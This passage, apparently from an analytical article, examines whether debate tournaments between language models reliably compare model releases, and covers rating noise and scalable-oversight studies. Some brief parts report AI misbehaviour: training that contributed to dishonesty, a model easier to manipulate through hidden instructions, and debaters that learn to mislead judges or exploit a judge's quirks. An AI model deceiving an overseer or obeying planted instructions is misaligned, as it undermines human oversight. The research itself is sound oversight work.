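ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With nine models, Σd² was 10 with the exchanges and 16 without them. If two neighbouring models trade places in a ranking that otherwise matches, Σd² rises by 2. The whole improvement is therefore equal to about three such swaps, which luck could easily produce. With 15 models the correlation was 92.14%, ahead of 88.73% for the best conventional benchmark in the comparison, but the researchers give no figure at that size for a version without the exchanges.

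Auto-Arena needs few debates to add a new model to its ranking, but it is not well suited to comparing a release with its predecessor. A new model debates only a few opponents with similar ratings, on 40 questions each. When Llama 3 70B joined a ranking of nine models, it beat Qwen 1.5, lost to GPT-4 Turbo, then debated Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku, and finished second. It never debated Llama 2 70B, which was already in the ranking. With 160 debates, Llama 3's rating would have a standard error of at least 27 points, which is precise enough to detect a gap between generations but not the small differences between most releases today.

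### The LLM Debate Benchmark

The LLM Debate Benchmark (2026), by the developer Lech Mazur, covers many more topics and much newer models. A panel of three judges decides each ten-turn debate, and the models then swap sides. The June 2026 snapshot has 683 topics and Bradley–Terry ratings for 35 models.

The top of the table changed quickly in the spring. Mikhail Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter about AI benchmarks, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered in first place in March, with a rating of 1617.5 at high reasoning effort. By June its rating was almost the same, at 1618.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 was 85 points ahead of it. Little can be concluded about Sonnet 4.6 from its steady rating, because the set of competing models had changed.

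The June snapshot contains nine version pairs, and the table lists the four in which the newer release has the lower rating. The win rate assumes the usual 400-point scale. The last column gives the number of matchups each release would need for the fall in rating to exceed its 95% margin of error, assuming that all their opponents were about equally strong and that there were no ties.

| Older and newer release | Older rating | Newer rating | Change | Older release's expected win rate | Matchups needed by each |
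|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 | 1703.9 | 1686.9 | −17.0 | 52.4% | 3,200 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 1606.9 | 1578.2 | −28.7 | 54.1% | 1,130 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, 3.7 Max | 1530.0 | 1490.8 | −39.2 | 55.6% | 600 |
| Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 | 1474.5 | 1430.2 | −44.3 | 56.3% | 470 |

The newer release has the higher rating in the other five pairs: GLM-5.1 and 5.2 from Z.ai, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 from Moonshot, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, MiMo V2 Pro and V2.5 Pro from Xiaomi, and Ernie 5.0 and 5.1 from Baidu. Ratings rose in five pairs and fell in four, which is as even a split as nine pairs allow, so the directions alone are not evidence that new releases generally debate better or worse than old ones.

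Ratings fell in all three American pairs, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and rose in five of the six Chinese pairs. If the four falls had been spread randomly across the nine pairs, they would have included all three American pairs about 5% of the time. But nobody predicted this pattern before seeing the ratings, and anyone who looks for patterns in nine results will usually find one. Developers that are further behind may simply have more room to improve in debate.

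Some of these pairs are more closely matched than others. DeepSeek's main version number changed between V3.2 and V4 Pro, and only the newer name has a tier label, so a rise there may partly reflect a different kind of product. The older Qwen model was a preview. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are more closely matched, provided both ran at the same reasoning effort.

### Which falls are larger than the noise

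If each release had debated every one of the 683 topics once, the difference between two ratings would have a 95% margin of error of about 37 points. Grok's fall would exceed that margin, Qwen's would barely exceed it, and GPT's and Claude's would not. But that is a lot of debating to assume of an independent project, since all 35 models would need about 12,000 matchups, or 24,000 debates. With 200 matchups per release, the margin would be 68 points, and none of the four falls would exceed it.

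Even the larger falls call for some caution, because they are the most striking results among nine pairs. If no release had really changed, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of nine independent comparisons crossed its 95% margin. Under the 683-matchup assumption, keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% would require a margin of about 52 points, which is more than Grok's 44-point fall. The ratings support at most the conclusion that Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.7 Max may have become somewhat weaker debaters by these judges' standards.

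Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would need even more than the 3,200 matchups in the table, because most of their contests were lopsided.

A general tournament also includes few direct debates between two releases of the same model. If a model's 683 matchups are split equally among 34 opponents, only about 20 are against its predecessor. A result based on 20 matchups has a standard error of about 78 points.

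Gaps should be small when makers release models so often. Meta took about nine months to go from Llama 2 to Llama 3, and their direct debates showed a gap of 131 points. At that pace, the six weeks between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would add about 20 points. The comparison is loose, since the two tournaments used different judges and topics, but it shows why a test that easily separated generations in 2024 can fail to separate neighbouring releases in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 could have improved at that rate and still scored below its predecessor by chance.

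### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on other tests

The newer Claude, Opus 4.8, did better than Opus 4.7 on most other measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Opus 4.8, reports that the model outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all of the company's capability evaluations. On ProgramBench, a programming test, thezvi reports 88% for Opus 4.8 and 84% for Opus 4.7. On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software work, Opus 4.8 had an average rank of 2.74, compared with 4.15 for Opus 4.7 (lower is better), and its main advantage was consistency.

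GDPval-AA, which tests models on professional office work, is a closer comparison because it also rates models through pairwise contests. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports scores of 69% for Opus 4.8 and 63% for both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By thezvi's calculation, Opus 4.8's rating implies that it beats GPT-5.5 in 66.7% of contests, a lead of about 120 rating points. Since Opus 4.7 tied with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 should also lead Opus 4.7 by roughly 120 points.

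In debate, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 109 points, close to its lead in office work on GDPval-AA. Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 126 points in debate, although the two are level in office work. So part of the puzzle is that Opus 4.7 was already much better at debate than its office work would suggest. Opus 4.8 then improved at office work, with no visible gain in debate.

*Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), by the evaluation company Andon Labs, reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and also did worse on Blueprint-Bench. If Opus 4.8 really is worse at debate, that would not be the only task on which it declined.

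### Explanations for the fall

Chance alone could explain a 17-point fall. Singh and colleagues saw a 17-point gap between two identical copies of one model on Chatbot Arena. If Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were equally good debaters, their scores would differ by at least 17 points about 37% of the time with 683 matchups each, and about 62% of the time with 200 each.

Chance is much less likely to explain why there was no large gain. Under the 683-matchup assumption, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 54 points to a rise of 20. Even with only 100 matchups per release, the upper end would be a rise of about 79 points, well short of the 120-point gain in office work. Points from two tests are not strictly comparable, but Opus 4.8 has nearly the same lead over GPT-5.5 on both, so the scales can't be very different for models at this level. Whatever made Opus 4.8 better at office work probably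 did not make it much better at winning debates.

A change of style could have held the newer model back. Anthropic found it substantially more likely to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Some users thought it equivocated too much or was too harsh, although thezvi, who reports these complaints, had not run into either problem. A debater that grants the other side's best point gives the opponent something to quote in the next speech, which could hurt its case over ten turns.

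Conceding a point could also help a debater, since a judge may trust a speaker who admits a weakness and then explains why it doesn't matter. Anthropic's finding comes from conversations in which nobody had told the model to defend a side, and the habit may disappear under a debate prompt. The transcripts could help settle this. If concessions caused the fall, Opus 4.8 should concede more often than Opus 4.7, lose more often when it concedes, and fall further behind on political topics than on technical ones.

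According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic also left out a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, because that training had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. This fits the poor result on Vending Bench, where a model has to bargain and make money. It also fits Anthropic's finding that, without added safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the material it reads.

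It is less clear that the omitted training would help in a debate. A debater faces an adversary and half of the time has to defend a side it might not choose, so training that made Opus 4.7 readier to bluff could have helped it. By the same reasoning, a model that Anthropic has trained to point out flaws in its own work might overstate its evidence less and so lose some debates. In that case the lower rating would come from a change that Anthropic wanted. But this is a guess about how training in one area affects another, and Opus 4.8 still has the second-highest rating given above for any model in these pairs.

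The test settings are another possible cause. Opus 4.8 adjusts how much it reasons before each reply, within limits set by one of five effort levels. It might classify a short debate speech as easy and reason less about it than Opus 4.7 did. thezvi observes that on one programming benchmark, raising the effort from its lowest level can make up for about one model cycle. Such a difference could easily hide a small improvement.

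A real loss of skill in argument is the least supported explanation. It should make the model worse at finding the weak step in an opponent's case or remembering what it has left unanswered. The coding and office tests don't measure either ability directly, but they require careful reasoning over long tasks, and Opus 4.8 did better on them. The Vending Bench result is weak evidence of a loss, because the change in training is a more specific explanation for that result.

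A direct contest could answer part of the question. Detecting a 120-point gain would take only about 70 matchups with a winner, though confirming a 17-point fall would take thousands. If Opus 4.8 showed no clear lead in those 70, a developer could instruct both models to concede nothing and run the matchups again. A lead that appeared only in the second run would suggest that style explained its absence in the first.

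## Debates over questions with a known answer

If Claude Opus 4.8 loses a debate about whether a city should ban cars, the verdict doesn't show whether it argued badly or declined to overstate a weak case. An open motion has no correct side, so the organisers can record only who won. If they use a question with a known answer and keep that answer from the judge, they can also record whether the judge picked the right side.

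Call the debater with the correct answer the true side and its opponent the false side. A new release debates an old one on a set of such questions, taking each side once. Let a be the share of debates it wins on the true side, and b the share it wins on the false side. Then

win rate = (a + b)/2

judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2.

The term 1 − b appears because the old release had the correct answer whenever the new one had the wrong answer. The win rate depends on the sum of a and b, while the judge's accuracy depends on their difference, so either can change without the other. If a and b both rise by ten percentage points, the new release wins more debates but the judge's accuracy stays the same.

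### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, rated the two sides separately, using models that are now several generations old. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words (7,000 tokens). Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. As in the debates run by Michael and colleagues, only the debaters had the story, and a program verified their quotations from it. The debaters spoke simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech.

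The researchers wanted debaters of many different strengths, so they made some more persuasive with best-of-N sampling. A debater wrote up to 32 drafts of each speech. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each draft alongside a stock reply in which the opponent merely insisted on its own answer. The debate used the draft that made GPT-4-Turbo most confident in the debater's answer. The procedure never used the correct answer, so it selected speeches only for how well they convinced a judge without access to the story. Some debaters also revised their speeches after criticism from another model, which helped less than choosing among many drafts.

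Twenty debaters built from four models met in a tournament. Each debated four opponents on 291 questions, arguing both sides of each question, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat the same model with a single draft in 77% of debates, a lead of 214 rating points. Claude 2.1 gained 70 points with four drafts instead of one.

Those gaps are much larger than the one between the two releases of Claude in the tournament, 1.3 and 2.1. The single-draft versions of the two releases never debated each other, but each debated a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that had 16 drafts. Claude 2.1 won 57.7% of those debates and Claude 1.3 won 55.1%, which puts the newer release about 18 rating points ahead. When other models judged the same transcripts, the older release led, by 22 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and by 10 with Claude 2.1. Even if every debate counts as independent, each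 of these gaps has a standard error of about 20 points, so none of them shows which release is better. A developer who gave only one release extra drafts could easily mistake the effect of the drafts for progress between versions.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues fitted two ratings for each debater, C for arguing the true side and I for arguing the false side. When debater 1 argues the true side against debater 2, the usual rating formula gives debater 1's chance of winning from the gap C₁ − I₂.

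Models had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and the gap between the two ratings (C − I) was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. When a model debates itself, the judge's accuracy depends only on this gap. When GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts debated itself, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, equivalent to a gap of 200 points. The same judge was right 48% of the time when given only the question and the two answers.

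Pressure to persuade made the judge more accurate in debate, but it had the opposite effect in consultancy, where no opponent could reply. As the number of drafts rose, consultants with wrong answers gained more than consultants with right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell, reaching 54% with 16 drafts.

The quotations probably explain much of the difference. A debater with the correct answer can usually find a passage that supports it, and the judge can trust that the passage is real. The judge did worse when the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, and better when they left only the quotations. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

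Part of the true side's advantage may also come from opponents that concede. Chatbot training favours honesty, and models assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded even when the instructions forbade it. A concession makes the judge more accurate without any skill from the other side. The researchers therefore advise developers to improve a debater's average rating across both sides rather than the judge's accuracy. They reduced concessions by picking plausible wrong answers and rewording the prompts.

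### How people judged the same debates

People were better judges than models. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts well. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference.

In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer was at fault for choosing poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. A debater that understood the stories better would therefore have won more debates and made the judges more accurate.

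Averaged over three model judges, two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts, had ratings of 79 and −60. The 139-point gap means Claude should win 69% of their debates. But when people judged each model's self-matches and consultancies, the two models produced very similar results, both worse than GPT-4-Turbo's. The researchers concluded that people and models would rank debaters differently because different things persuade them.

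This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the two models never debated each other in front of people. Human accuracy in a self-match measures only C − I, which can be the same for two debaters even if one is much stronger on both sides. The consultancies are better evidence, since they show how well each model persuades on its own. A developer who wants to know which release people find more persuasive still has to test both with people.

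### Tasks without a hidden text

The stories gave the debaters an advantage over the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results would hold when that advantage was in ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and only three involved a text that the judge couldn't see. The others covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated in the main experiments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

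The researchers also ran debates among different models, and among versions of the same model with different settings, and used the results to rate each debater. Debaters with higher ratings made judges more accurate across a range of tasks, but the effect was smaller than in the story debates. Best-of-N sampling had little effect on the judge's accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text. On a set of exam-style benchmarks, a GPT-4 judge that heard two copies of GPT-4 debate mostly did worse than GPT-4 answering alone. They suggest that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the transcript and rely on its own knowledge. In a test of two releases, such a judge decides many debates in favor of the true side regardless of what either debater says, so those wins are not evidence about the debaters.

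Kenton and colleagues tested a variation closer to ordinary use, in which the consultant chose which answer to defend. The judge was as easily convinced when the consultant chose wrongly as when it chose rightly. In the matching form of debate, one debater defended the answer it would have given by itself and the other opposed it. The judge then followed wrong choices much less often, but rejected right ones slightly more often. A release that wins this kind of debate more often may simply be choosing the right answer more often, so a developer should record how often each release chose correctly before concluding that either argues better.

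### Claude Opus 4.5 against itself

Carro and colleagues provide the most recent evidence, with a much stronger debater. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. Participants chose a statement, read the debate, and chose again.

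The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 who judged a pair of statements, read one debate, and then judged the same pair again (p = 0.028, after correction for multiple tests). After reading the debate, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the true statement, and 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the false one.

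The debates moved people towards the right answer, since 35% of those who were wrong at first switched, compared with 11% of those who were right. A group that starts below 50% could also improve by guessing again, because guesses tend towards an even split, but guessers would abandon right and wrong answers equally often. With 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

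Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Of the 41 who started with the right answer, 18 switched, as did 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong one. They changed their minds more often than the people who read debates, but showed no tendency to move towards the right answer. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Consultancy would have scored higher than debate on a test that counted only how many people changed their minds.

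The researchers also grouped people who had read the same debate into panels of three and counted their votes. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when the votes of more confident members counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

Since both debaters were Opus 4.5, the judge's accuracy is also the model's win rate on the true side. The 92 readers' accuracy of 57.6% corresponds to a gap of 53 points between C and I. The 88% accuracy of the human judges in GPT-4-Turbo's story debates corresponds to about 346 points. Those judges had training and verified quotations, while readers of the Opus 4.5 debates had no way to check what either side told them, so the larger gap doesn't show that the older model argues more truthfully. Comparing two releases by this gap requires keeping the questions,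 judges and rules the same.

### Model judges of the same debates

The table gives the accuracy of model judges before and after the Opus 4.5 debates, without special instructions about what to believe. The last column holds p-values corrected for multiple tests.

| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
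| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2's gain is just significant at the 5% level, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss, 12 judgments out of 190, just misses it. The two results are about equally uncertain, so it would be wrong to accept one and dismiss the other as noise. The small Gemma model's loss is much clearer. Its accuracy fell from nearly three in four to no better than chance after it read both sides.

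Most of these judges already knew the answers, which left little room for improvement. So Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold a general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Neither change is significant, but they suggest that the debate mostly strengthened the belief the judge already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told judges to stay in character but also to revise the belief if given sufficiently strong reasons, so some of the difference between the models may reflect how each weighs conflicting instructions.

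In a comparison of two releases, the judge's starting accuracy matters as much as its final accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash picks the true side 93% of the time before the debate begins, so a debater's 96% win rate on that side is weak evidence of good arguments until the organiser subtracts the judge's starting accuracy.

### When a judge can use the debate

Model judges seem to benefit from debate under fairly specific conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution and defended it. Another copy critiqued it and was free to agree or disagree, so neither copy had to defend a position it had not chosen. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct.

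The judge's measure was macro-F1, the average of its scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. Each score falls if the judge misses solutions of that kind or mislabels others as that kind. A judge that always agrees with the proposer therefore does badly, even if most proposals are correct.

| Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
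| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking for 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but only 16 to 31% in debate, where it tended to summarise the critic's claims.

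The researchers acknowledge that five pairings can suggest this explanation but can't establish it, and the two conditions were always both present or both absent. The explanation fits Gemma's collapse in the Opus 4.5 debates, since a judge too weak to check any claims can only respond to how the speeches sound. It fits Claude Sonnet 4 less well, because that judge could answer most of the questions itself.

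Most of the improvement came from the critic's first speech. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairings where debate helped. In a tournament of ten-turn debates, most turns may therefore have little effect on whether the judge is right, although they could still affect which debater looks better.

Weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A test with a second pair of models could not confirm the pattern because its judges hardly differed in ability.

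### Scoring the two sides separately

A higher win rate is most likely to reflect more truthful arguments when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and the judge can check their claims. The story debates met both conditions. On an open motion with a model judge, an organiser can't tell whether either condition holds. Scoring the sides separately makes it possible to check directly whether winning reflects more truthful arguments.

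In this example, an old release debating itself wins 75% of the time when it argues the true side, and so 25% when it argues the false side. A new release then debates it on the same questions. The table shows three ways the new release could win 60% of these debates, and one way it could win only 40%.

| New release compared with the old | Wins on the true side | Wins on the false side | Overall win rate | Judge's accuracy |
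|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Better only when right | 95% | 25% | 60% | 85% |
| Better on both sides | 85% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Better only when wrong | 75% | 45% | 60% | 65% |
| Gives up when wrong | 75% | 5% | 40% | 85% |

An ordinary tournament would give the middle three releases the same score. The one that improved only when arguing for the false answer has become better at misleading the judge, and few developers would want to ship it. In the last row, a release that concedes false positions is rated well below its predecessor, although it makes the judge more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 may have changed in this way, if its lower debate rating is real. On questions with known answers, it would then do worse than Opus 4.7 mainly when arguing for the false answer.

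The old release's matches against itself are essential to this test. If the new release wins 85% of its debates against the old one when arguing the true side, it may be good at defending the truth, or the old release may be bad at defending falsehoods. The self-matches measure how often the old release wins on the true side against the same opponent. If it wins 75%, the new release does ten percentage points better.

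Better results when arguing the true side can still come from style. Confident, well-organised speeches might sway an undecided judge towards either side, and a judge who already leans towards the truth leaves less room for improvement on the true side. An organiser can check by measuring the judge's accuracy without any debate and looking separately at the questions the judge initially got wrong. If a release corrects those verdicts when arguing the true side, but doesn't overturn correct ones when arguing the false side, it has made the truth easier to see.

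Splitting the results by side also makes them less precise. With 100 questions, a win rate near 75% on one side has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, and so does the self-match win rate it is compared with. A change on one side would have to exceed about 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 questions, the threshold falls to about 4 percentage points, still more than the 2.4 that the 17-point rating gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would imply.

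## A model against itself or an altered copy

Two public releases of a model can differ in their training data, in the behaviour their maker rewarded and in how long they reason before replying, and outsiders rarely know all the differences. Even a clear win for one release therefore doesn't show which difference produced it. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing one thing about a model and having the altered copy debate the original. Any gap in their results must then come from that change or from luck.

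### Changing nothing

A self-match is a null test, a check in which the true difference is zero. The two copies are identical, so each should win half of the debates. If 200 matchups produce a winner, chance alone would put one copy's share between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. A share of 62% would point to a fault in the test. Perhaps the judge prefers whichever debater comes first in the transcript, and the program always lists the same copy first.

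A developer comparing two releases can make the null test more useful by entering the old release twice, once with its own settings and once with the settings prepared for the new release. If the second entry wins more often, the new settings, such as a longer speech limit or higher reasoning effort, are giving it an advantage that would also inflate the new release's score.

The null test can't detect a judge's taste in style, because both copies write the same way.

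The developer also needs to know that the test can detect a real difference. Testing a copy with a known advantage can show this. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts per speech won 77% of its debates against the single-draft version. If a test misses an advantage that large, its failure to find a difference between two releases is very weak evidence that they debate equally well.

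### Asking the debaters who is winning

Asking the debaters who is winning avoids the cost and biases of judges. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) covers 60 debates among ten models, which privately estimated their chances of winning after every round. In separate runs, the researchers told each model that its opponent was "without question another copy of yourself" with the same competence. In a further version, they added that its chance of winning was therefore exactly 50%.

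| What the model faced | Average estimate at the start | Average estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent in the main debates | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy, with the 50% chance stated | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one of the two debaters can win, so their estimates of their own chances should add up to 100% at every stage. By the end of the main debates, they added up to about 167% on average. A debater can have good reason to grow more confident, for instance after a weak reply, but its opponent should then become less confident by the same amount. Instead, average confidence rose in all three conditions. Even models that had just read that their chance of winning was exactly 50% grew more confident as they argued.

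These estimates can't replace a judge. In a typical debate, both releases would report that they were winning. Subtracting one estimate from the other would help only if both releases were equally overconfident, and a new release may well be more or less overconfident than its predecessor. A maker that trains a model to admit flaws in its work, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8, might lower the model's estimates without making it worse at debate. The estimates also depend on the prompt's wording. Telling a model that its chance of winning was 50% lowered its opening estimate by 14 percentage points, about the difference that a 100-point rating gap would make to its chance of winning.

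The estimates might still be informative if each model gave higher ones in the debates it went on to win. But a developer could check this only by comparing the estimates with a judge's verdicts.

The verdicts in this experiment were unreliable. A jury of AI models decided the debates, and it was unanimous in only 38.3% of them. The side opposing the motion won 43 of the 60 debates, or 71.7%. If the two sides had been equally easy to argue, a split that lopsided would occur about 0.1% of the time. But the finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on the jury, because two estimates that add up to 167% must be too high whoever won.

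### A copy that had seen the exam

Cao and Zhao altered a model in a way that should raise its test scores without making it cleverer. They drew 50 questions at random from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and had one model defend the official answer to each while another proposed an alternative. GPT-4o judged the debates without being told which answer was official. Each of the 55 pairs debated every question twice, swapping roles, for 100 debates per pair and 5,500 in all.

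In this format, the stronger model usually wins even when it argues for the wrong answer. Mistral 7B, the weakest debater, won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when it defended the official answer. The format is therefore good at ranking models of very different ability, but a win is poor evidence that the winner argued for the truth.

Cao and Zhao trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 questions. Its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46 of 100 debates against the original model. The researchers conclude that the training improved the copy's memory without deepening its understanding, and that debate reveals the difference.

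The debate results are too close to show which model is better. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, the copy's true win rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 56%. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 46 to 54 nearly half the time. Cao and Zhao also point to a substantial drop in the copy's ability to question official answers when it faced DeepSeek V3, but the number of debates involved is small.

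| Wins against DeepSeek V3 | Original Llama 3.1 8B | Copy trained on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the official answer | 11 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Questioning the official answer | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 17 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

The drop amounts to three debates, and the copy won two more than the original when defending. Ratings fitted to the whole tournament put the copy 27 points behind the original on the paper's scale, which gives it an expected win rate of 48% against the original. These figures show no gain in debate from 16 more correct exam answers, but they don't establish a loss. Confirming a true win rate of 46% would take about 1,200 debates with a winner.

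The absence of a gain is also less surprising given that both debaters see the official answer in their instructions, so having memorised it gives a model no advantage. This makes leaked answers worthless, which is useful in itself because an organiser can keep using an exam that has ended up in training data. But showing that debates detect understanding would take another altered copy, trained on the subjects behind the questions but not on the official answers. If that copy answered more questions correctly and also won more debates, the case would be much stronger.

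When the two Llama models debated each other, GPT-4o's verdicts depended little on which answer was correct. The copy won 24 of its 50 debates defending the official answer and the original won 28 of its 50, so the official answer won 52 of 100 debates, about what chance would produce. This fits GPT-4o's instructions, under which it didn't need to work out the correct answer.

The rule that the defending side wins any debate still undecided after five rounds could hide a real difference between two models. Each model defends half of the time, so these default wins are split evenly and pull every score towards 50%. For example, if a fifth of the debates go undecided and a model wins 40% of the rest, it scores 42%. When Cao and Zhao tested seven judges, the weakest one failed to return a usable verdict so often that four very different debaters finished with 149 to 151 wins each.

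With GPT-4o as the judge, the rule probably made little difference. The 5,500 debates contained just over 11,000 rounds, an average close to the minimum of two, so few debates can have reached the fifth round.

Cao and Zhao ran a second tournament on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions. Each pair had 896 debates, which lowers the standard error to about 1.7 points. The trained copy did not take part, though that many debates would have been nearly enough to settle the question about it. The tournament did include two generations of Meta's models, and Llama 4 Scout beat Llama 3.1 8B in 78% of their debates. But Scout was also the judge, so same-family preference may have added to its lead.

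### Copies trained to win debates

An experimenter can also train a model directly to win debates and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights, during training. An early and a late checkpoint then resemble two versions of a model with one known difference, the amount of this training.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The work is now several model generations old. Both debaters opened at the same time, read each other's openings and then gave one more speech each. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained by debating itself.

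During practice, the model wrote two alternative speeches at the same point in a debate. A program played out the rest of the debate from each one, and the judge's average final confidence in the model's side became that speech's reward, r. The two rewards set a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other:

P(speech 1 preferred to speech 2) = 1/(1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If one speech leads to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target is an 80% preference for the first. Training shifted the model's probabilities of writing each speech towards such targets. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

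To measure progress, Arnesen and colleagues held a tournament among the checkpoints on 433 new questions, with the models swapping sides on each. Against the average checkpoint, the model trained only by imitation would win 31% of the time, and the fully trained one 67%. That puts them 262 rating points apart, so the fully trained model should beat the earlier one in 82% of matchups. The reported figure is 82.5%, so the ratings fit well.

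Judges also became more accurate, though by much less. When each checkpoint debated itself, the judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained model than with the early one. The researchers put the probability of such a rise occurring by chance at less than one in a million. A small rise makes sense because the model practised both sides, and improvement on one side largely offsets the effect of improvement on the other on the judge's accuracy.

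### Better arguments or a fooled judge

The trained debater could have won by learning the quirks of one judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts. To test this, they also had an unmodified GPT-4o judge the checkpoints. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98. The debater had clearly learned more than one judge's quirks, although OpenAI made both models and they may share some weaknesses.

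The fully trained debater's speeches quoted 96% more words from the story than the early checkpoint's did. A program had verified these quotations, so the increase should help any judge.

Training for consultancy, in which the model argues without an opponent, had a different result. The early model convinced the judge 36% of the time and the fully trained one about half of the time, but the judge became no more accurate. Consultants came to rely less on quotations, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Their success also carried over poorly to GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.51. A developer who measured only how often each checkpoint persuaded the judge would have seen progress in both experiments.

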